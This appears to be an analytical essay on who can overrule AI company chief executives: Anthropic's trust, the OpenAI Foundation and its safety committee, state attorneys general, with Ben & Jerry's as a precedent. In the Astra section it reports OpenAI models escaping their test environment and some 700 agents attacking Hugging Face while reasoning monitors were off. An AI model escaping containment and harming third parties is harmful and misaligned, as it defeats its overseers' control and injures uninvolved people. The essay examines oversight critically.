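The founders and employees can therefore prevent a dismissal when the designated seat is in dispute. They have much less power to act against the trust, because they cannot remove its other three directors and only the trust can nominate the designated one. If they reject a nominee, the seat is empty and the board will probably split three to three, with the chief executive still in office.

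A deadlocked vote is enough to protect Amodei, but not to approve a merger or a change in the charter against the trust's wishes. Mowshowitz's word "overrule" fits the first case better than the second. It would fit both if the designated director regularly voted with the founders, because together they would have a working majority of four.

The founders would also need most of the seven to agree, the committee to contest the trust's decision, and then a majority in the employee vote to go against the trust. After the OpenAI staff's letter supporting Altman, it seems plausible that a popular founder could win such a vote, though less so if the trust had first published evidence of serious dishonesty.

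Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then face three directors chosen by the ordinary shareholders, who are unlikely to be as united as the founders. Nothing in the sources indicates that the special rule for the designated seat would end, so the employees could still decide who held that seat.

### A vacant seat and the chief executive's casting vote

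The deadlock in the table is a real possibility. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three of the trust's directors and three elected by shareholders: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

The forum writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote if they were a director and had no conflict of interest in it. Amodei would plainly have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but he would not need the casting vote, because a tied motion fails and he would keep his job.

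The casting vote would matter more in other decisions. Suppose the board votes on releasing a powerful model, with the trust's three directors against and the other three in favour. Amodei could use the casting vote to approve the release. Otherwise the board would not have approved it, though he might still be able to go ahead if management can make the decision without the board.

Published accounts do not settle whether Amodei still has this casting vote. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing, and the company did adopt a new one. Neither the Reuters report nor 凤凰网's account mentions a casting vote in the new structure, but a short news report could easily leave out such a detail. It is safest to conclude only that he had the vote in early October.

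An empty seat can also stop a vote from taking place. Under Delaware's default rule, a meeting needs a majority of the full board, counting empty seats, which at Anthropic would be four directors. The three trust directors could not dismiss anyone if the other three directors stayed away. With a fourth trust director, they could meet and decide by themselves. Anthropic's bylaws may set a different number.

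If a vacancy leaves the trust without its majority, the trust can normally restore it by electing a director. If the vacancy is in the designated seat, however, the nominating committee can contest the trust's choice, and the trust might have to win an employee vote to recover its majority. The published accounts do not say which of the four seats is the designated one.

### Who the trustees are and who chooses them

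The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Trustee Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

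The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance, but Zinner does not mention any power for the committee to block their choice. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their colleagues can reappoint them without limit.

The trustees are well protected from staff and investors, who cannot vote them out, but less well protected from each other. If three of the four lose patience with the fourth, they can choose someone else when that trustee's one-year term ends. A trustee who wanted to challenge the chief executive would have to keep the other trustees' confidence for long enough to do it.

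Self-selection also lets the first choices have a lasting influence. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who then gained the power to pick their successors. Shah is the only one of the five still serving. In April 2026 the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, according to the web essay *The Trust*. Cuéllar had left by October. Half of the current trustees had served less than six months when Anthropic went public.

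Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees included an AI safety researcher, while the current four come from global health, security policy, economics and physics. Judging a chief executive's honesty does not require much knowledge of machine learning, and a former central banker may be good at it. Deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release requires more, so the trustees would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

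### How the trust got its majority, and how long it kept it

Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation without a trust, so its investors and founders chose the directors. The trust was meant to change that. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as an addition to the basic corporate form, built on a special class of shares.

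The company created the Class T shares in 2023, when it closed its third main funding round. The trust's power was to grow as Anthropic passed certain dates and funding totals, and in any event the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At the same time, investors in that round and later ones got a board seat of their own.

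By 2024 the expected timetable was faster, with the trust electing two of the five directors from July of that year and three from November. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust had held the right to elect four of them since February.

The majority came about a year before the final deadline and about 17 months after the date expected in 2024. A delay of a few months would be reasonable, since the 2024 dates marked when the trust could first make an appointment and finding the right director is worth that time. It is harder to defend a delay of more than a year, during which the trust had less control than its founders had advertised and nobody outside could tell why.

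The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust again had three of the six directors. While Anthropic prepared its listing and the founders arranged their new voting rights, the trust had left itself unable to outvote the other directors, though there is no evidence that it wanted to.

### What it would take to end the trust

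Anthropic's shareholders could also respond to a dismissal by trying to abolish the trust. The charter in force in early October gave them no way to do this alone. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any rule for a termination vote had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

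According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. The report gives this rule when describing the period after the founders' special control has ended. It does not make clear whether the rule also applies now, or whether the Class F share would count in the vote.

If it did count, the founders could block a termination vote on their own, because the other shareholders have only 49.9% between them. To carry one, the founders would need a fraction x of the Class A votes such that

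50.1 + 49.9x ≥ 85,

which gives x ≥ 34.9 / 49.9, or about 70%.

The founders also own Class A shares, which makes their task a little easier. Lichtenberg estimates that they hold about 240 million each, or 1.68 billion in all. Before the listing, Reuters reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at the offer price of $83. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold roughly a third of the total as Class N shares, which leaves about 12 billion in Class A. On these rough figures, the founders have about 14% of the Class A votes.

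The table compares three ways of counting the 85%. The last column shows how much support the founders would need from everyone else whose shares counted.

| Shares that count | Founders' part of the total | Can the founders block a termination vote alone? | Support they need from the others to carry one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes F and A | About 57% | Yes | About 65% |
| Class A only | About 14% | Not quite | About 83% |
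| Classes A and N | About 9% | No | About 83%, in practice including Amazon and Google |

Blocking a vote takes slightly more than 15%. If only Class A shares count, the founders are close enough to need only a few allies. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. But the founders' holding will shrink as they give their shares away. If they kept only a fifth of it and the recipients voted independently, the founders would have about 3% of the Class A votes.

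The third way of counting is the least likely because Class N shares generally carry no vote, but a private trust agreement could define "shareholder" in its own way. Under that count, Amazon and Google could together block a termination vote with their combined 28% of the stock, though neither could quite do so alone.

Turnout also matters if the rule requires 85% of all votes that shareholders could cast, because not voting then has the same effect as voting to keep the trust. Many small investors never vote. Under the Class A reading, low turnout alone might therefore keep the trust in place, even if every shareholder who voted wanted to end it.

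Under the Class F reading, the trust would be safest from a termination vote while it took no action against the founders. No combination of outside investors can abolish it as long as the founders support it. If it dismisses Amodei and the founders turn against it, they start with 57% of the votes and need about two-thirds of the rest to abolish it. The share price may also have fallen sharply by then, and investors may be looking for someone to blame.

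### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, dates from before the trust had a board majority. It argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. On this view, Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

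The argument is partly about law, since a trust that investors can easily abolish has power only with their permission, and partly about what investors would accept. One commenter on the post, considering a pause in development lasting months or years, suspects that companies like Google and Amazon have more power than the trust or the employees, because otherwise they would not have invested. The reply is that investors often put money into ventures that might lose everything if the possible gains are large enough. Their investment therefore does not prove that they have a secret way to control the company.

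A related worry was that the company and some stockholders could sue the trustees. In a later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic reported being told that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. The critic welcomed the answer but had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious.

Part of the criticism, the claim that ordinary stockholders can simply overrule the trust, looks wrong after events in 2026. The trust can now elect a majority of the board, and Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights. If the 85% rule applies roughly as reported, investors would find it very hard to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes.

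The trust's main weakness now lies inside the company. It controls three board seats freely, and a fourth only if the nominating committee or the employees agree. Its majority depends on keeping every seat filled, which it failed to do for most of 2026. The shareholders who decide whether the trust survives may also be the founders, one of whom is the chief executive it might one day want to remove.

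Investors keep some power through their contracts. Suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, although Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Dismissing the chief executive could therefore cost Anthropic money if it slowed sales, even if no investor voted or made a threat.

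The listing has made that danger less immediate. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the board removed the chief executive this winter and a lender withdrew, the board would not have to give in within days. But the company's longer-term commitments of roughly $900 billion far exceed its cash, so it would still have to win investors back eventually. The cash also would not stop researchers from leaving.

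Anthropic could answer much of the remaining criticism by making the trust's terms easy to find and check. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor the trust's separate voting agreement was public, and loops thought the voting agreement might restrict whom the trust could appoint. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its October prospectus, but published accounts of them do not establish that the full trust agreement was included. Employees may one day have to vote on whether the trust can replace a director in order to remove the chief executive. Before voting, they would need to know what would happen if they approved, including whether the founders could then get shareholders to abolish the trust.

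## The OpenAI Foundation and the state attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation has more legal control over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove any of them without a vote by founders or employees. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the Foundation may one day want to dismiss.

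This structure took effect on 28 October 2025. Under OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. Two state attorneys general pressed the company to change the plan. They were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Each then agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of conditions.

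### What the Foundation owns and what it controls

At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the commercial company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%, according to Fried and Reiter (2026). The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, calculates that if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole sum, the Foundation now owns

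26% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 22.3%,

which is worth about $190 billion at that valuation.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from this percentage. A single Class N share carries a majority of the votes in director elections, so OpenAI can sell new shares to investors without weakening the Foundation's power over the board. The commercial company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new share that carry a vote on directors.

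These rights last only while the Foundation keeps its Class N stock. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock. The board would owe a legal duty to the mission when deciding, and handing control to investors could well lead to a lawsuit. But nine of the eleven people making the decision would also be directors of the company that the stock controls.

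Investors can remove up to a third of the commercial directors each year by a two-thirds vote, which amounts to three people on a board of nine. Fried and Reiter expect this power to matter little because the Foundation can immediately choose replacements. They describe the vote as open only to shareholders other than the Foundation, whereas Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement counts the Foundation's shares in the total. If those shares count and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need between 86% and 90% of their own votes to carry it.

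### How the Foundation could dismiss Altman

The commercial board can dismiss Altman by majority vote. If all nine directors vote and he opposes his own dismissal, five of the other eight must support it.

As a second route, the Foundation's board can replace commercial directors who want to keep Altman, and the new directors can then dismiss him. Replacing them takes six of the Foundation board's eleven votes. Two could come from Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the Foundation directors who have no vote on the commercial board, so four of the eight shared directors would be enough. These numbers assume ordinary majority rules and stay the same if Altman takes no part in either board's vote.

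Kolter and Christiano can therefore decide the result when the other eight directors are evenly divided. If five of the eight want to keep Altman, he stays, whatever Kolter and Christiano have learned about him. The Foundation's right to replace the whole board is a weak check on the commercial directors, because most of the people exercising it would be voting on their own removal.

### What the attorneys general required

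The California memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions. The table shows the conditions most relevant to who can overrule the chief executive.

| Subject | Condition | Where it leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Commercial directors may consider only the mission, not investors' interests | OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue |
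| Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | It may require safeguards or halt a release, even of a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The contract that gives it an approval right is not public |
| Chair of that committee | The chair may not be a commercial director, but may attend that board's meetings and receives its information | The chair depends on what management tells the board |
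| Second outside director | One more Foundation director must stay off the commercial board within a year | All the others may sit on both boards |
| Independent majority | Most commercial directors must be outside management and free of compromising interests | The commercial board decides who qualifies |
| Reporting | The company must publish a yearly report, and its executives must be available to meet California's office every quarter | The meetings are private |

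The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how many days. Delaware requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

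These clauses give the attorneys general time to object but do not clearly give them a veto. California can charge the Foundation for the state's costs in "making the determination" on a proposal, but the memorandum does not specify what happens if the determination is negative. The attorney general would probably have to go to court to block the proposal.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both parties have accepted. The memorandum sets no fines. It has no end date, and both parties must consent in writing to terminate it, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. But a future attorney general could agree to release the company, and the memorandum does not require a judge or the public to approve.

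The memorandum binds the nonprofit, and a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed it on the nonprofit's behalf. This is a small sign of how close the two organisations are.

### How a disputed model gets released

OpenAI developed its Astra model over the summer of 2026 and has since released it. Not For Private Gain criticised the company's handling of Astra shortly before the release. That review came too early to show what the Safety and Security Committee decided, but it identifies several places where the process can fail.

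OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews new models first. It applies the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on when a model is safe to release, to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework. But the framework listed no safeguards for critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company paused part of its training, promised new safeguards and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing, but the group had no agreed standard for judging the new safeguards.

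The group may also lack the facts. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests, and the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

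After the advisory group makes its recommendation, Altman or someone he designates decides, and the group cannot overrule either of them. The rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission applies to directors, including Altman, but does not clearly cover a delegate who is not on the board.

It is also unclear whether skipping the advisory group would break the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework does not give the advisory group the tasks it has under the older rules, and mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. An executive who ignored the group might therefore break company policy without exposing OpenAI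 to a fine.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to intervene. Kolter, who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee has some real authority. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed or for how long, and a company that accepts a short delay might still resist losing an important product.

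It is also unclear whether OpenAI must get the committee's approval before each release. The memorandum provides for an "effective approval right" in line with earlier practice, but OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out that practice. If management needs approval first, an unfinished review blocks the release, but if the committee has to object, management can release a model the committee has not examined.

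The committee's power is clearest at the time of release, which may be too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee also oversees safety practices during development and may require "mitigation measures", so it could argue that it can order a pause in training, though the memorandum does not explicitly grant that power. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the attack, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

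If management released a model against the committee's order, the Foundation could sue under its contract or replace the commercial directors. Replacing them would take six votes on the Foundation's board, where everyone except Kolter and Christiano also sits on the commercial board. An attorney general could also sue, but a lawsuit would take at least weeks, far longer than the minutes needed to launch a model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't undo the harm users have already done with it.

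### How independent is the Foundation?

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board, which met the condition about a second outside director. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and led similar work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all evaluations of models.

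The *OpenAI Report Card* describes Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and suggests it may be a publicity move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports that suspicion, but the choice of Christiano is some evidence against it, because OpenAI had safer choices if it wanted a quiet director. He can judge technical evidence himself, which few company directors can do, and he has publicly taken catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

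Many of the other directors have business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors who served before Christiano arrived as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, respectively, both OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer too. But D'Angelo already ran Quora when he voted to remove Altman in 2023, so such ties do not determine how a director will vote.

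The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It will receive an undisclosed number of additional shares if the value of OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The money would go to the charity, not to its directors. But the directors decide which causes it supports, and a committee that delays a profitable model may also delay grants for medical research.

For these reasons Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, worries about directors who serve on both boards. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. She considers the final settlement better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she thinks outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

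Aprill's point about secrecy applies to critics as well as to the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Kolter's testimony about the two delays came out only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Until then, outsiders could not have told whether the committee was doing its job or doing nothing. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from within, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessments should reveal more about the models than about the Foundation directors' decisions.

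Jesse Fried has almost the opposite worry. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He means that the law still lets them sacrifice investors' money to the mission. The charter requires them to ignore profit in safety matters, and they can weigh profit against the mission more or less as they like in other matters.

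Aprill and Fried can both be right, since Fried describes what the directors may do and Aprill describes what they are likely to want. Fried expects nothing drastic from the present directors. He and Reiter add that the directors might hold back because engineers could take an abandoned project to another company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. None of the attorneys general's conditions weakens that threat.

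The Foundation also seems to have few people to do the work. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff who help the committee oversee OpenAI, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to free help from the commercial company's employees, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on how much it reasonably needs. But those employees would be checking the work of their own managers. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

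### The attorneys general as overseers

Bonta and Jennings are better insulated from pressure by OpenAI's staff and investors than any director is. They hold elected office, so staff and investors cannot dismiss them. They have no shares to lose, and a threat by staff to resign from OpenAI does not put their own institutions at risk.

The attorneys general's authority comes from charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those formed elsewhere. Public Citizen points out that California law also lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes.

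The same law limits what the attorneys general can do. They supervise the Foundation, and have authority over the commercial company only through the Foundation's rights and the conditions OpenAI accepted. None of those conditions lets either attorney general dismiss Altman. To remove him, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty by keeping him. Evidence that he had deceived the directors about a dangerous model might be enough, but a disagreement about how fast OpenAI should move almost certainly would not be.

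Even the extent of the California attorney general's authority has been disputed. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned arguments over it and over whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI's consent to the San Francisco court's jurisdiction removes some of that doubt, but only for disputes about the memorandum.

Charity law also requires an attorney general to protect both the charity's mission and its assets, which are mostly OpenAI shares, and these duties may conflict here. If forcing Altman out halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $95 billion at the March 2026 valuation. An attorney general who forced him out for safety reasons would have to show that accepting this loss was consistent with taking good care of the charity.

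Political pressure could also affect the attorneys general. The memorandum begins with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is that both headquarters stay there. OpenAI cannot dismiss California's attorney general, but it can threaten to leave the state, and voters may blame an official who drives away a large employer. Nothing public suggests that this has influenced either office. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and both offices obtained more than OpenAI first offered.

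The attorneys general's greatest weakness is probably a lack of expertise. Fried and Reiter cite the view that attorneys general are too busy and short of staff to police nonprofits properly. Delaware needed outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis just to review the restructuring. The memorandum lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Bonta could not use this clause to charge the Foundation for a specialist to check whether the committee was right about a model like Astra.

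Attorneys general also enforce consumer law, which applies directly to the commercial company. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The investigation could lead to changes in ChatGPT, but it concerns harm to customers, not who should run the company.

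### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted plans for a listing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. In August its finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

As of early December 2026, no request to loosen the conditions is publicly known. In September, Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the commercial company's charter since the restructuring, and no sign of any step that would have required 21 days' notice. But notices to the attorneys general and confidential drafts of a prospectus are not automatically public, so a request could exist without outsiders knowing.

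Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. He told Gioino this may happen if investors balk at the structure and offer a low price for the shares. The attorneys general would then face considerable pressure to agree, since the Foundation itself would be richer if the shares sold for more.

OpenAI could also go public without changing the conditions. As the memorandum is worded, the company does not have to notify California of a sale of ordinary shares to the public unless the sale changes control, the mission or the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. The contract is less protected than the rights. The company must promptly send California any material amendment to the contract, but it could do so after the amendment takes effect, unless the amendment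 also reduces the committee's authority.

A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over how OpenAI's directors balance profit and purpose. While a Delaware public benefit corporation is private, only shareholders with at least 2% of its stock can bring such a suit, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Investors could sue whether they thought the directors too cautious or too reckless, but they would struggle to win, because the law protects almost any decision by informed directors who have no personal interest in it.

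## What happened when mission guardians used their power

Jesse Fried's worry that OpenAI's directors could sacrifice too much for their mission comes largely from the case of Ben & Jerry's. He and Idan Reiter know of only three companies that took investors' money and let people the investors had not chosen override them for a purpose sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter consider the first two failures.

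### The argument against guardians nobody can remove

A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it cannot pay mission guardians according to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure that the way accountants measure profits. It can only protect them from investors, by letting them choose their own successors and giving investors no way to end the arrangement. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals".

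Guardians who have neither a reward nor a boss may give in to commercial pressure, as most critics expect, or they may go too far. Their role includes costing investors money when the mission requires it, so such losses are not in themselves a failure. Fried and Reiter think the arrangement fails when guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They call this "double trouble" and find it at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

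Their remedy is a termination vote like Anthropic's, which would let a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. The threat of removal should keep guardians from doing anything that majority would strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that he expects such guardians to "push things in a certain direction" without going too far. He and Reiter think the public would still have protection. If humanity were really at risk, they expect that most investors would not object to the guardians' actions, or would fear that removing the guardians would bring public criticism and government intervention.

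That last step is the least secure, because people would probably disagree about whether the model was dangerous. Investors who thought the guardians were wrong would believe they were stopping a costly mistake.

The paper does not claim that guardians always fail, and it acknowledges uncertainty about whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully insulated. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper describes. Two failures among three companies cannot establish a failure rate, so the argument depends on what went wrong in each case.

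### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $43.60 a share and agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it.

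These directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors in good faith. The directors could therefore overrule the chief executive on some subjects but could not dismiss them.

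Both sides kept their conflicts private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that it would damage the local economy.

The arrangement broke down after Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided in July 2021 to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

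The directors could not even control the announcement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The staff who ran the website reported to him, so the directors had to give their objections to NBC, the American broadcaster.

Fried and Reiter argue that the board exceeded its powers, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and its charter called the mission "nonpartisan". But the directors' reading of the mission was at least arguable. The mission statement quoted in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) also commits the company to eliminating injustice in international communities and seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace, and Unilever said at first that it had always recognised the board's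 right to make decisions about the social mission.

### What the decision cost, and how Unilever reversed it

The board's decision led several American states to order their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. The decision also led to lawsuits against Unilever in the United States and Israel, an investigation by the Israeli competition authority and criticism from US senators.

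The loss in market value is harder to attribute. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, with the shares down more than a fifth after six months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement and warned that rising commodity prices would reduce its margins. In January 2022 investors also reacted badly to its failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The ice cream dispute probably explains only part of the fall, and nobody has shown how much.

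In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, a licensee who was about to lose his contract. The settlement made him the owner of the local business, with the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to stop these sales had led to a deal that made them permanent.

The board voted 5–2 to sue. A federal judge refused to block the transfer while the case continued, finding the claimed harm too speculative. The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter see these payments as money extracted by directors who had the power to cause trouble.

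The settlement led to another lawsuit in November 2024, in which the directors accused Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza. They later alleged that Unilever had ousted Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever said he had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. It mainly cited commercial reasons, since ice cream earned lower margins than its other products, but the separation also protected Unilever from any future decision by the Ben & Jerry's board. Magnum then introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only the two company appointees were left.

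The charity that Ben & Jerry's finances was also vulnerable. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying that its trustees had resisted an audit. A year later the foundation warned that it might have to stop operating, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funds (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

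### Was the independent board strong or weak?

Van den Hoek, writing before the separation, viewed the board more favourably than Fried and Reiter did. She compared the protections in the 2000 agreement and found the directors' power to choose their successors "surprisingly resilient". After 25 years under an owner with different aims, the board still held its own views and was willing to sue. Its vetoes and Unilever's promises proved much weaker, because Unilever could act first and leave the directors to seek a remedy.

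She attributes the long peace more to luck than to good design. Nobody negotiating in 2000 could have foreseen a dispute over the West Bank. Because no contract can list every future conflict, she advises founders to settle who controls the company rather than rely on a list of protected subjects. That advice suits AI companies particularly well, because their directors cannot know what models will be able to do in five years.

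Later events weakened her case. Magnum emptied the independent seats within weeks by changing the bylaws. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth (*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, Claims Journal, 2026). He ruled that the directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Their powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, Inklebarger, 2026).

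The judge did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still find that Magnum could not remove them this way. Magnum also defended its treatment of Mittal in September by accusing her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

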